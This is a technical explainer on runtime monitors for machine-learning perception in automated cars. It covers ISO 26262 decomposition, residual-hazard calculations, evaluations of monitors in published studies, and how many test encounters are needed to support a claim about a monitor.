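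The mechanism must also act within the fault-tolerant time interval, the time from the fault to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. Engineers can often calculate this interval for a broken part. In an unfamiliar scene, the time available depends on how far away the pedestrian is. A car travelling at 40 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs 7.7 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the monitor and fallback have 1.1 seconds before the brakes must take effect, but at 10 metres they have only 0.2 seconds. The earlier rule of waiting for three high-scoring frames would use up those 0.2 seconds.

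A learned monitor needs a safety mechanism of its own, because it raises no alarms if it crashes. The trade magazine *In Compliance* distinguishes primary mechanisms, which stop faults from violating a safety goal, from secondary ones, which deal with latent faults. For a learned monitor, a secondary mechanism could send it a stored image at every startup and check that it raises an alarm. This test can detect that the monitor has stopped working, but not that it never learned to flag a costume.

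### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the share of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. Suppose an image sensor fails 100 times in a billion hours. In 60 of these failures the picture goes blank, in 30 it shows stripes, and in 10 it freezes. A learned monitor that flags every blank or striped picture, but not a frozen street that still looks familiar, has a coverage of

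(60 + 30) / 100 = 90%

ISO 26262 sets targets for a related measure, the single-point fault metric. Ansys' *FMEDA and Diagnostic Coverage Metrics* lists them as 90% for level B, 97% for C and 99% for D. This monitor would just meet the target for B if the sensor were the only part involved and any of its failures could violate the safety goal.

The calculation needs a list of failure modes and a rate for each. Engineers can list the failure modes of an image sensor, but not all the unfamiliar scenes a car might meet. Missing a costumed pedestrian is also closer to a systematic failure, one that follows deterministically from a cause such as a gap in the training data. Given the same frame again, the same network will normally make the same mistake. Tudoor's *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* points out that the standard's analysis of systematic failures leaves out their probability.

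A 60% detection rate on costumes is therefore not a diagnostic coverage of 60%. It can still be useful evidence under ISO 21448, which also requires the manufacturer to estimate how often the car will encounter costumes.

### ASIL decomposition and independence

Decomposition allows developers to replace one strict requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) requires the elements that carry them to be sufficiently independent. The software company No Magic lists the permitted ways to split a level D requirement, with the original level in brackets:

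- C(D) and A(D)
- B(D) and B(D)
- D(D) and QM(D)

A developer can give the perception component and its monitor level B each, instead of level D, only if each redundant requirement is enough to achieve the safety goal without the other, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). An OOD monitor with a fallback cannot meet this condition, because it can't be expected to raise an alarm when the detector misses someone who resembles the training data, such as the pedestrian in the dark coat.

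The need for independence is a further obstacle, because it rules out both cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another's, and common cause failures, in which both fail for the same reason. In ISO's example, a system compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system does not detect the fault. A detector and a monitor that share features or training data can likewise fail together, for example by both treating a grey mattress as road.

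A second copy does not help against such errors, because both copies behave alike. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* explains this for systematic failures in general. If developers cannot show sufficient independence, both requirements keep the original level.

Even a valid decomposition does not relax the requirements for random hardware failures, and ISO still requires reviews, audits and assessments at the safety goal's original level. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), by participants in the development of ISO 26262, reports that some companies apply the method in ways that do not fully match its intent. ISO also excludes nominal performance from Part 9, which contains the rules on decomposition, so following those rules does not show whether the monitor detects enough unfamiliar objects.

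### Freedom from interference

Freedom from interference is the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* distinguishes it from independence, which also covers common-cause failures. Developers might show, for example, that a QM monitor cannot overwrite the braking software's memory, use up its computing time or block its messages.

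This concept fits a learned monitor well because the argument concerns the computer rather than what the network has learned. Engineers can limit the monitor's memory access and processor time, then test whether those limits hold when it crashes. The monitor may also need protection from the perception component. If the pedestrian goal depends on the alarm, an overloaded perception component must not delay that alarm. This is harder to ensure when the monitor reads the perception component's features, because it has nothing to score if that component stops.

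This allows a manufacturer to add a monitor of unproven value without putting the rest of the system at risk, provided the analysis also covers needless alarms. It does not make the monitor better at detecting costumes.

### A learned monitor as the only check

In the simplest architecture, a learned monitor is the only check on the perception component. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) cites a study by Ferreira and colleagues, who found that most OOD-based detectors produce many false alarms and missed detections when judged by whether they catch the model's failures. One reason is that how unfamiliar an input is only loosely predicts whether the model will get it wrong.

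With this architecture, when the driverless car's detector misses a pedestrian, the level D goal depends entirely on the monitor's alarm. There is no second means of detection to support a decomposition. Rigorous development could make the monitor's code less likely to fail, but it would not help the monitor catch detector errors on inputs that look familiar.

The survey recommends combining several monitoring approaches for different aspects of perception. It also describes the effect of perception errors on system-wide safety as an unsolved problem and an obstacle to certification.

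### A learned monitor beside a second sensing channel

A second sensing channel, such as lidar with its own software, can detect a pedestrian directly. If lidar detects a solid object in the lane, the car can brake without identifying it. Such a channel could in principle achieve the safety goal alone, so it is better suited to decomposition than an OOD monitor. The learned monitor could then add protection in scenes unfamiliar to both channels.

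If the second channel also runs a network that reports only known classes, it may discard the costume as the camera network does. A channel that responds to any solid object avoids this weakness, but it may brake for a plastic bag or miss a thin cable. Heavy spray can also blind both sensors.

In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) tested a rule-based comparison of two channels, without an OOD monitor. Their "function monitor" calculates a zone around the car from its speed and steering angle, then compares the objects that a camera network and a lidar network report within that zone. It reports an inconsistency unless the objects' class, distance, width and height all match within set limits.

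The team placed a stationary 1:8 scale model car on a laboratory track and tried three scenes:

- A wooden dummy stood outside the zone, where only the lidar channel detected it. The monitor reported no inconsistency.
- The dummy stood inside the zone, and again only the lidar channel detected it. The monitor reported an inconsistency.
- A traffic light stood inside the zone, and both channels detected it. The monitor reported no inconsistency.

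All three results were as intended, but they show only that the comparison works in simple cases. The team did not measure error rates or test a fallback. The algorithm also treats two empty object lists as consistent, so if both networks miss the costumed pedestrian, it raises no alarm. This resembles ISO's case of the two drifting temperature sensors. Both channels use the same type of network, YOLO Nano, which makes shared errors more plausible.

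### A formally specified checker

The Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME) checks the perception output against rules that engineers have written in temporal logic, a notation for how signals may change over time. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, give this example:

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) → F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

G means "always", ∧ means "and", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point within 0.1 seconds". The formula therefore means that whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. Software converts such formulas into small monitoring programs.

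Yang and Wang tested one rule on the object detector YOLOv4 in the driving simulator CARLA. The rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within a 30-metre cone ahead to have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used under 0.1% of the detector's processor time and under 1 MB of memory.

In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor flagged 29 of the failures, or 93.5%. In one scenario, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, low sun caused the detector to miss a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor flagged that a tracked person had disappeared.

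These figures are less impressive than they look. Yang and Wang measured the detector's reliability by the same rule that the monitor enforces, which favours the monitor. They also call the absence of false alarms strong evidence, although their 95% confidence interval extends to a false alarm rate of 3.6% per scenario. A hundred short simulated drives cannot show that a monitor meets a limit like the one in the earlier emergency-braking example, which allowed one unintended braking per 100,000 km.

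In both missed failures, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the specification and propose a rule that a real pedestrian must not be labeled "statue". The simulator can check this rule because it contains the true identity of every object. A car on the road would need another sensor or model to supply that information.

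### Does a formal specification give a clear path to certification?

Yang and Wang argue that FAME offers a "clear, defensible, and auditable path" to certifying AI systems. They propose pairing an AI component responsible for a level D function with a monitor that developers can verify to a lower level, such as B. This does not match the permitted decompositions. If the monitor has B(D), the AI component must also have B(D), which is difficult for a learned component to meet without a complete specification. If the AI component has only QM(D), the monitor must have D(D). In either case, the monitor and its safe-state mechanism must be able to achieve the safety goal independently.

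Yang and Wang also present the monitor's detection of failures as diagnostic coverage, but their 93.5% cannot count towards the targets of 90% for level B or 97% for level C. The figure is a share of simulated scenarios that they designed to be difficult, and it includes no hardware failure rates.

The checker still has an advantage over a learned monitor because engineers can inspect its short formula, verify that the program implements it and trace it to a safety goal. Most of ISO 26262's software methods suit such a program. Engineers can use them to show that the checker enforces its rule correctly, but not that the rule is sufficient or that the inputs are accurate.

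In the costume example, the detector reports a clear road. No object has the label "pedestrian", so the condition in the formula is false and the rule counts as satisfied. The checker, working as specified, therefore does nothing. Yang and Wang acknowledge that FAME cannot protect against "unknown unknowns" that no rule covers.

But written properties can cover scenarios nobody foresaw. For example, engineers could require the perception output to contain an object wherever lidar measures something solid and taller than 30 centimetres in the car's path. This rule would apply to a costumed pedestrian, an overturned lorry and objects nobody has thought of, as long as lidar can measure them. Salay and Czarnecki make the related point that a specification can cover infinitely many inputs, while a training set is always incomplete. The lidar rule would still miss a low mattress, and might make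 the car stop for a cloud of exhaust.

A formal checker therefore gives a clear way to certify part of the argument. The manufacturer still has to justify the choice of rules, show that the measurements the rules rely on are reliable, and estimate the risk from hazardous errors that break no rule.

### A combined cage of monitors

Combining the two kinds of monitor could fill some of these gaps. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture in which several AI models analyse the surroundings and a function monitor compares their results. When one model disagrees with the majority, a voter excludes it. A separate learned OOD monitor, called the anomaly monitor, checks camera images for unfamiliar objects or behaviour. Its alarm is meant to switch the car to a simpler, non-AI processing path that groups lidar points and identifies objects by shape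 and size.

The researchers equipped a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and lidar and tested it in a parking lot. In one scene, they attached a poster of a car to a box on the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model did not assign it to any vehicle class. When the box entered the safety zone, the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. The test used only two AI models, so a majority vote could not have determined which was right.

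In the other scene, a person lay on the road in front of the car. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and triggered an emergency stop. The car also recorded the scene, and the researchers used the recording to retrain the perception model. On a second visit, the model recognised the person, and the monitor raised no alarm.

Retraining fixed a known problem, but the test used the same kind of scene as the retraining data, so it does not show whether the model would recognise someone lying on their side in different clothes. If the model missed that person, the anomaly monitor might no longer flag them, because people lying on the road are now less unusual in the training data. After such retraining, the manufacturer would have to test the perception model and monitor together again.

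Aslam, Habib and colleagues describe their evaluation as qualitative. They tested each monitor separately and did not validate the switch to the path without AI, which would keep the car driving after an anomaly. That path also needs its own evidence, because it represents pedestrians as cylinders and vehicles as rectangles and so may misjudge a person lying down or an inflatable dinosaur.

For the driverless car in town, a more defensible design would assign the level D requirement to a rule-based lidar channel that can brake on its own, and QM(D) to the learned perception component. The hardware would still have to meet the level D targets. FS Micro's *Article #56* concludes that random hardware failures in a microcontroller with a QM(D) requirement remain subject to level D. The learned monitor would stay outside this decomposition. Its developers would show that it cannot disturb the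 braking channel, treat needless braking as a hazard, and claim under ISO 21448 only that its alarms on unfamiliar inputs reduce risk by a measured amount.

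## How much risk a monitor removes

A monitor with a respectable detection rate can make a vehicle more dangerous, because hazardous perception errors are rare and the monitor has many chances to raise a false alarm.

### The residual hazard rate

The calculation uses five quantities:

- u is the number of hazardous perception errors per hour in unfamiliar situations.
- d is the monitor's detection rate on those errors.
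- r is the probability that the fallback succeeds after a correct alarm.
- a is the number of false alarms per hour.
- h is the probability that a false alarm leads to a hazardous event.

In an average hour, the monitor misses u(1 − d) errors. It detects the other u·d, but the fallback fails in u·d(1 − r) of them. Adding these gives u(1 − d·r), and false alarms contribute a further a·h. The residual hazard rate is therefore

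R = u(1 − d·r) + a·h

Suppose a car has u = 0.0001, or one hazardous error every 10,000 hours. Its fallback succeeds 95% of the time, and one false alarm in 10,000 leads to a hazardous event. Its monitor makes one decision per ten-second window, or 360 an hour, so a false alarm rate of f per window gives a = 360f.

| Monitor | d | a | Hazard from errors | Hazard from false alarms | R per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
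| None | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Good monitor | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0000145 | 0.000001 | 0.0000155 |
| Random alarms in 5% of windows | 0.05 | 18 | 0.000095 | 0.0018 | 0.0019 |

The good monitor removes about 84% of the hazard. Random alarms cause 18 needless fallbacks an hour and make the hazard rate about 19 times as high as it would be without a monitor.

The fallback limits how much risk any monitor can remove. If r is 0.95, even a monitor that detects every error and raises no false alarms would leave 5% of the original hazard. In the earlier town-driving example, the monitor and fallback together had to stop at least 90% of hazardous errors. At the same r, the monitor would have to detect about 95% of them, before any allowance for false alarms.

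R covers only unfamiliar situations, so the manufacturer has to add the hazardous errors on familiar inputs to it. The value of a must also include alarms on unfamiliar inputs that the perception component handles correctly, such as an oddly painted lorry, because braking for them is also needless. Testers who count false alarms only on familiar recordings will underestimate a. The formula also gives a rear-end collision the same weight as a struck pedestrian. If the acceptance criteria set separate limits for light, severe and fatal injuries, the manufacturer needs a separate calculation for each.

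### Why beating chance is not enough

A monitor reduces risk only if u·d·r is greater than a·h. Replacing a with 360f gives the break-even condition:

d / f > 360h / (u·r)

For the illustrative car, the right-hand side is 0.036 / 0.000095, or about 379. The monitor reduces risk only if its detection rate is more than about 379 times its false alarm rate per window. Random alarms have a ratio of 1. The invented costume monitor in the first section had a ratio of 20 at its strictest threshold, although its rates were per frame.

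The same condition limits false alarms to 0.95d per hour, where d is the fraction of hazardous errors the monitor detects. A monitor that detects all of them could raise almost one false alarm an hour before it did more harm than good. At a detection rate of 60%, the limit is one false alarm every 105 minutes.

Better perception makes the condition harder to meet. If developers reduce u to a tenth of its former value, the required ratio rises to about 3,790. A monitor that made an early version of the car safer could therefore make a later version more dangerous, even if d and f stay the same.

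A gentler fallback makes the condition easier to meet. If the car only slows down a little and h falls to one in a million, the required ratio is 3.8, provided r stays the same. In practice r would probably fall, because gentle braking stops fewer collisions. If h fell below about 2.6 in ten million with r unchanged, even random alarms would reduce risk, but that would be a reason to drive more slowly all the time.

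Developers can also suppress alarms that are irrelevant to the car's path. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) argues that perception failures are too frequent for the car to start a fallback after each one. Its monitor raises an alarm only when a failure significantly endangers the planned motion. This lowers a, but it also lowers d if the monitor mislocates the unfamiliar object.

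### Estimating u and h

A perception error causes a collision only in certain traffic situations. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability of such a situation, taken from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. A car spent 19.9% of its time behind a vehicle that was braking or that it would soon reach, so about one severe miss in five would lead to a collision.

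They also estimate that human drivers on these motorways have one accident with severe or fatal injuries every 130,000 hours. The good monitor in the illustrative example leaves one hazardous event every 65,000 hours. If every event caused a severe injury, the car would have such accidents about twice as often as a human driver.

Oboril and colleagues then tested an academic lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as a separate error, which gives about 12 errors an hour (the paper gives the unit as "errors/second"). Counting each miss once gives about two an hour. One timely alarm can deal with a whole miss, so u should be based on misses rather than frames. The paper acknowledges that its model does not account for how long errors last.

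The model also treats perception errors and dangerous traffic situations as independent. This is doubtful because dense traffic both hides vehicles from the sensors and brings them closer. If errors are more common in dangerous situations, multiplying the two averages underestimates u.

The value of h depends on how long a false alarm lasts as well as on the distance to the car behind. Oboril and colleagues consider two cars travelling at 130 km/h, where the first brakes at 8 m/s² because of a false alarm. If the alarm lasts one second, a severe collision follows only if the second car is less than 20 metres behind. A longer alarm is dangerous at greater distances. If the fallback is to stop the car in its lane, the manufacturer therefore cannot use a value of h measured with brief braking.

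### The warning time that the fallback needs

The success probability r depends on how early the alarm comes. The earlier calculation of the time left before the brakes must take effect has the general form

t = D/v − v/(2b)

where D is the distance to the obstacle, v the car's speed and b its deceleration. In a driving simulation, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, allowed emergency braking from two seconds before each crash, at speeds of up to 50 km/h. With braking at 8 m/s², this leaves 1.1 seconds at top speed for detecting the hazard and reacting. If the fallback is a driver who needs ten seconds to take over at 130 km/h, the alarm must come about 440 metres before the obstacle.

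An alarm that comes too late still counts as a detection in a frame-by-frame test. Suppose the good monitor raises an alarm on 90% of hazardous errors, but only two-thirds of these alarms come in time. The useful detection rate is then 60%, and the residual hazard rate rises from 0.0000155 to 0.000044.

The software between the detector and the brakes also affects the available time. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, consider a car approaching a stopped vehicle. A tracker keeps track of the vehicle when the detector misses it, but loses it after nine consecutive misses. By their calculation, another five misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, this is 1.4 seconds after the first miss and half a second after the tracker loses the vehicle.

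Some monitors predict errors to gain time. *TRIM* (2026) summarizes a lidar detector's internal activations over successive frames and uses them to flag objects that the detector is missing or will soon miss. On the nuScenes driving dataset, it separated failures from correct operation better than an otherwise matched monitor that used single frames. This approach suits failures that build up, such as when a lorry gradually hides a cyclist, but it can give little warning of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.

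### When the monitor and perception fail together

The formula requires the monitor's detection rate on hazardous errors, but papers usually publish its rate on unfamiliar inputs. In an invented example, a car meets 10,000 pedestrians in unfamiliar clothing. The detector misses 100 of them, and each miss is hazardous. Two monitors each raise an alarm on 9,000 of the pedestrians.

| | Alarms on the 9,900 pedestrians detected | Alarms on the 100 pedestrians missed | Detection rate on unfamiliar inputs | Detection rate on hazardous errors |
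|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that fails independently | 8,910 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| Monitor that shares weaknesses with the detector | 8,960 | 40 | 90% | 40% |

The conditional miss probability is the probability that the monitor misses a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. It is 10% for the first monitor and 60% for the second. Both monitors look equally good in a test on unfamiliar clothing, but with the illustrative car's other values, the first leaves a residual hazard rate of 0.0000155 and the second leaves 0.000063, about four times as much.

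Shared features are one cause of such joint failures. *LFA* (2026) introduces a monitor that learns to predict detection errors from several layers of the object detector's own network. This target is closer to d than unfamiliarity is, but both this monitor and *TRIM* depend on the detector's features.

Separate networks don't guarantee independence either. Software engineers found a similar problem when separate teams wrote programs from one specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 24 versions had failures, and they failed together significantly more often than they would have if they were independent. Programmers with similar backgrounds tended to misread the specification in the same way. Hatton later showed that using several versions can still improve reliability even if they aren't independent, so the practical problem is to measure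 how strongly they depend on each other.

A plausible number cannot replace this measurement. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models dependence between perception and the software that decides how the car drives. In some experiments, the driving software's failure rate is 0.001 when perception has failed, but only 0.000001 or 0.00001 when perception has worked. The two rarely fail together in this model, but the researchers note that this result depends on the values they chose. Likewise, a manufacturer that picked a conditional miss probability of 10% for a monitor would be assuming most of the safety benefit without measuring it.

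### When better perception weakens the monitor

The detection rate on hazardous errors can fall even when the monitor stays the same. Terrosi and colleagues trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions. They tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, with and without an emergency-braking monitor. The monitor used lidar and software without machine learning, while the driving network used other sensors.

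| Default traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second version without the monitor, but 18% more with it. Further training had removed many of the dangerous situations that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining ones were difficult for it.

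With the monitor, the fifth version crashed an average of 0.174 times per km across four traffic levels. Someone who assumed that the monitor was still as effective as it had been with the second version would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low. A manufacturer therefore needs to test the monitor and perception system together after every change, rather than measure d once and multiply it by the error rate of each new perception release.

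Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their simulated car was very unsafe, and false alarms could not cause crashes in the experiment. With the fifth version in default traffic, the monitor raised false alarms in 0.6% of time steps, or about one every 17 seconds at ten steps a second. On a real road, the monitored car could therefore compare much less favorably with an unmonitored one.

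### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Evaluating a monitor inside a vehicle requires measures of both its benefits and its costs. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three, each averaged over the test scenarios:

- Safety gain is the safety score of the monitored system minus that of the same system without the monitor.
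- Residual hazard is the safety score of a system with perfect perception minus that of the monitored system.
- Availability cost is the progress that the system makes without the monitor minus the progress it makes with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to u, the hazard without a monitor. For the illustrative car, the good monitor has a safety gain of 0.0000845 per hour and a residual hazard of 0.0000155 per hour. Random alarms have a safety gain of about −0.0018 per hour. Availability cost also depends on the driving time lost to each alarm.

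Testers can measure accidents avoided and journeys interrupted by replaying the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes. Guerin and colleagues did this with a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke and sun flare. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast fell too low or if detections in consecutive frames were inconsistent.

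| Event that counts as a hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught 76% of the hazard with little downside when measured by detector errors, but it prevented only about four of eight collisions and cut the car's driving time by 80%. An alarm stopped the simulated car for the rest of the run, so occasional false alarms were enough to remove most of its driving time. A real car could often continue after a false alarm, so it would lose less time. However, unlike the simulated car, it could not stop instantly, so it might avoid fewer collisions.

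The three measures can also show whether a monitor detects errors better than chance. Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on small photographs with altered brightness. When each wrong prediction counts as one unit of hazard, dividing safety gain by total hazard gives the share of errors detected. Dividing availability cost by the share of correct predictions gives the rate of needless alarms. For a monitor that used the classifier's own features, both rates are 23%, so it did no better than chance. A monitor with a separate network detected 57% of errors but also flagged 45% of correct predictions. One small experiment is not conclusive, but the result fits the concern about shared features.

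Combining monitors can also reduce availability. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports a test on vision-based aircraft landing in which about 20% of images caused errors. An ODD monitor, an OOD monitor and a third type of monitor together rejected about half of those images, with an availability cost of about 0.3. If this cost is the share of all images rejected needlessly, the monitors rejected about 38% of harmless images, and they rejected error-causing images at only about 1.3 times that rate.

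### The fuzzy perception monitor

Salvi and colleagues used the same three measures to test an interpretable monitor, which predicts missed objects from conditions such as weather, time of day, brightness and contrast. It groups similar conditions and learns a "fuzzy" rule for each group, so a scene can belong to a group to some degree. Training on street images produced ten groups, and the detector was predicted to be unreliable in two of them. The team excluded those conditions from the ODD and tested the monitor on validation images from the remaining ones.

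A miss counted as hazardous if it involved a stopped car in the region directly ahead. The table shows the results for these misses.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.00152 | 0.00228 | 0.431 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.00218 | 0.00349 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.00114 | 0.00380 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.00480 | 0.00087 | 0.769 |
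| Fuzzy monitor | 0 | 0.00495 | 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor detected none of the hazardous misses and had the highest residual hazard of the five monitors. On hazardous misses, then, the abstract's claim that it increased safety more than existing monitors is wrong. The abstract's other claim is that the fuzzy monitor maintained availability. It reduced availability only slightly, but that is no achievement by itself, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would have the same safety gain and would not reduce availability at all.

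Salvi and colleagues attribute the zero gain to the small amount of hazard left within the restricted ODD. This limits the possible gain, but it does not explain why the fuzzy monitor achieved none. The neural network detected about 85% of the hazardous misses, but only by also flagging about 77% of the other images.

The values correspond to only about a dozen hazardous misses, too few to rank the monitors reliably. Random alarms on 3.2% of images would catch none of them about two-thirds of the time, so the fuzzy monitor may be no worse than chance. The table is also inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057.

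The fuzzy rules may be more useful for setting the limits of the ODD. For example, engineers can read in the rules that the detector is unreliable on city streets on clear nights with poor visibility, and exclude those conditions. They would then need a different monitor to catch hazardous misses in the remaining conditions.

### Risk and coverage

*Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) measures how perception improves when an OOD monitor rejects part of the network's output. Coverage is the share of the output that the monitor accepts. For a network that labels every pixel, risk is one minus the overlap between predicted and true areas, calculated on the accepted pixels. Plotting risk against coverage for each monitor threshold gives a risk-coverage curve.

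In Henriksson's example, the risk is about 0.12 when the monitor accepts every pixel. A stricter threshold reduces the risk to 0.05 and coverage to 0.62, which meets a requirement for at least 95% overlap and 50% coverage. No threshold achieves 98% overlap, so engineers with that requirement would have to change it, train the network further or restrict the ODD. These figures come from the network's training set, so performance on new streets is likely to be worse.

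Rejecting pixels at random would leave the risk roughly unchanged. The curve therefore shows whether the monitor finds errors better than chance, unlike AUROC, which measures how well the monitor separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. In some of Henriksson's experiments, rejection increased the risk, which he attributes to unfamiliar scenarios and overfitting. Suppose 12 of 100 outputs are wrong, and the monitor rejects 25 outputs, only one of which is wrong. The remaining 75 outputs include 11 errors, so the error rate rises from 12% to almost 15%.

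This "risk" is still far from a vehicle's hazard rate. A distant pedestrian may cover only a few hundred of two million pixels, so missing one hardly changes the overlap. The curve also leaves out harm from needless rejections, a weakness that Guerin and colleagues identify in such measures. At a coverage of 0.62, the car has no accepted label for 38% of the pixels. If it brakes whenever some of those pixels lie in its path, the false alarms could reduce safety more than the better labels improve it.

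## What test data can show about a monitor

To calculate the residual hazard, a manufacturer needs the monitor's detection rate, which testers must estimate from a limited number of encounters. They can estimate the rate directly for kinds of unknowns they can name and stage, such as people in full-body costumes. For kinds nobody has named, every estimate depends on an assumption about how those kinds relate to the data testers already have.

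### Testing one named kind against chance

Suppose testers stage 20 independent encounters with costumed pedestrians, and the monitor's false alarm rate is 0.05 per encounter. Random alarms at that rate would flag exactly k of the 20 encounters with probability

C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k encounters from 20. Summing these terms gives the probability of getting each result by luck.

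| Detections in 20 encounters | Probability with random alarms |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 64% |
| At least 2 | 26% |
| At least 3 | 7.5% |
| At least 4 | 1.6% |

At the 5% level, four detections are therefore enough to reject chance, but three are not.

This is a weak standard. At 95% confidence, four detections in 20 show only that the detection rate is at least about 7%. The observed detection rate of 20% is four times the false alarm rate, but the monitor in the illustrative car reduced risk only when that ratio exceeded about 379.

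The false alarm rate must use the same unit as the detection rate. If an encounter lasts 30 frames and an alarm on any frame counts as a detection, independent random alarms on 5% of frames would flag 79% of encounters. Detecting 16 of 20 costumes would then be no better than chance.

The estimate of the false alarm rate must also be accurate. If the true rate is 8%, random alarms produce four or more detections about 7% of the time, so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. Even with an accurate estimate, a supplier that tests a worthless monitor on 50 kinds of unknown has a 55% chance of getting four or more detections on at least one of them. An assessor therefore needs to see the failed tests as well.

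### How many encounters a useful claim needs

A safety case usually needs a minimum detection rate. Let α be the highest acceptable miss rate and δ the acceptable probability of wrongly approving a monitor. A monitor that misses a share α of encounters detects all of n independent encounters with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Testers need this probability to be at most δ:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

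n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, use this bound to plan how much data to record. The same reasoning gives the driving distance for a fleet test without any events. For δ = 0.05, n is roughly 3/α.

| Detection rate to show at 95% confidence | Encounters needed with no misses | Encounters needed if one miss is allowed |
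|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 | 29 | 46 |
| At least 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| At least 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

As in a fleet test, testers must decide in advance how many misses to allow, and a strict test fails many good monitors. A monitor that detects 95% of costumes exceeds the 90% requirement but has only a 23% chance of detecting all 29.

For the residual hazard, only encounters in which the perception component makes a hazardous error count towards n. If the detector misses one in 100 pedestrians in unfamiliar clothing, as in the earlier example, testers would need about 2,900 encounters to collect 29 misses, and the monitor would have to raise an alarm on all 29 misses.

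### What counts as an independent unit

A camera that films a costumed pedestrian for three seconds at ten frames a second records 30 frames. If the monitor flags all of them, testers have only one of the 29 independent successful encounters they need. Patel and Jung report that ISO/PAS 8800 lists nearly identical consecutive frames split between the training and test data as a lack of independence.

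Separate encounters can be dependent too. Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for this in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by including the probability that a test fails when the previous one failed. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of encounters overall, but after one miss it misses the next encounter half the time. Its misses come in clusters, so long runs without a miss are more common. The monitor completes 299 encounters without a miss about 22% of the time, compared with 5% if the encounters were independent. Testers would need about 590 encounters to bring the 22% down to 5%.

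The right unit to count also depends on the claim. Filming the same dinosaur suit on 299 streets can support a claim about that suit on such streets. To support a claim about costumes in general, testers need a sample of different costumes, in which this suit counts only once.

### Learn then Test

Developers usually try several thresholds and choose the one that performs best, which biases its measured error rate downward. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this with hypothesis tests. Before looking at the calibration data, developers list candidate thresholds and set a limit on the error rate. For each threshold, they then test the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds the limit, and they may use only thresholds for which they can reject it.

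Developers can control the overall risk that a threshold will pass by luck by testing the thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. Suppose they want at most 1% false alarms, accept a 5% risk of error and have 1,000 independent familiar encounters.

| Threshold | False alarms | Probability of so few if the true rate is 1% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.004% | Pass |
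| 0.90 | 2 | 0.3% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 4 | 2.9% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 7 | 22% | Fail, so testing stops |

They can use a threshold of 0.85. A threshold that produced ten false alarms would match the 1% limit exactly in the sample, but it would fail the test because its true false-alarm rate could easily be higher.

The method can also control several error rates at once. With a separate sample of costumes, developers could require a threshold to meet limits on both missed costumes and false alarms.

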